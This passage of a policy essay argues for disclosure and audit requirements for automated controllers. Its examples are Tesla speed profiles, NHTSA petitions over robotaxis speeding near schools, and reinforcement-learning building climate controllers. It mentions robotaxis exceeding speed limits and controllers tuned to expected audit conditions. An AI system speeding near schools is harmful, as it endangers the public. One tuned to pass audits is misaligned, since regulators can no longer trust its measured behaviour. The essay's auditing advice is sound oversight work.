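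From the names, a driver can tell how the profiles rank but not how far above the limit each will go. SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* reports that in July 2026 Tesla removed the setting that let drivers cap the excess themselves. The next month, police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone, and the driver blamed the software. Compared with driving at the limit, that speed saves about 24 seconds per mile and gives the car about twice the kinetic energy. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* describes a journalist's car reaching 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone on the "Standard" profile.

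Two anecdotes can't establish how the profiles usually behave. An outside tester could find out by driving the same roads repeatedly in each profile and recording the speed, the limit and the surrounding traffic. Tesla may also have given European regulators a testable promise that its cars will stay within 10% of the speed limit, which would be up to 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, a Swedish press report from Dagens PS, mentions the promise but cites no document for it.

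Most recently, on 9 October 2026, NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents and no crashes. The petitioner's evidence is three links to videos. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open an investigation, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*. Some of these vehicles are Cybercabs, which have no permanent steering wheel or pedals, so NHTSA can't answer the petition by saying that the person behind the wheel is responsible.

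### The least to ask for

No agency is likely to open an inquiry into a cold office, so building occupants have to ask for information themselves. The table lists the minimum information for each group to request.

| Who asks | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Occupant | The aims in the reward and those left out; the comfort range and occupied hours assumed for their room; that room's temperature record; a person who can change the settings |
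| Operator | The reward formula with all its constants; the discount factor and time step; limits enforced outside the policy; the range of conditions in training; raw logs of commands and results; a dated changelog |
| Regulator | Everything above; a working copy of the policy with a simulator; complaints and manual overrides; the weights used at each site |

An operator should put its list into the purchase contract, because the vendor has much less reason to agree after the sale. Access to raw data needs its own clause, since vendors often withhold that data.

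If a developer will disclose only one figure, the best one to request is the realised exchange rate from comparable buildings, in kilowatt-hours per degree-hour, with its uncertainty and baseline. An occupant can judge it without understanding the software, and an operator can check it against the building's own logs. It won't show whether the controller leaves out an aim such as quiet, so the occupant's list starts with the aims.

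Developers often object that this information is a trade secret. The objection is reasonable for a trained network, which may reflect years of data collection and engineering. It is weaker for a two-term reward formula, because most building controllers use a published formula and a competitor would still have to do the training. It is weakest for the exchange rate, which describes what customers receive. A developer can also disclose more to a regulator than to the public. NHTSA requires a company that claims confidentiality to submit a complete version and a redacted one for publication.

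But redaction can leave the public with almost nothing. Since 2024, NHTSA has been investigating how FSD performs in glare, fog and dust. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the inquiry's public page were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. A contract or law should therefore name the items that a developer may not redact, starting with the list of aims and the measured results.

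The security objection is stronger for some items than for others. An attacker with a copy of the policy could search for false sensor readings that make thousands of heat pumps switch on at once, which is a good reason to let auditors test the policy on a protected computer instead of publishing it. But knowing that a controller gives up one degree-hour to save 3 kWh would hardly help an attacker.

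Developers also worry that people will game a controller once they know its rules. A tenant who learns that it heats only occupied rooms might leave a fan heater in front of the motion sensor. This can waste energy, but it also shows the operator that the tenant wants heat when the controller doesn't provide it. The operator can withhold the exact sensor thresholds and still tell tenants which aims the controller takes into account.

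Developers can also game an audit by tuning the controller to the test conditions they expect. A fix can be too narrow even without any intent to cheat. NHTSA understands that Tesla has dealt with the problem at the Joppa junction, but good behaviour there is now weak evidence of how the cars behave at other red lights. Auditors should publish in advance what they will measure, keep the test days and places secret, and compare the results with logs from ordinary weeks.
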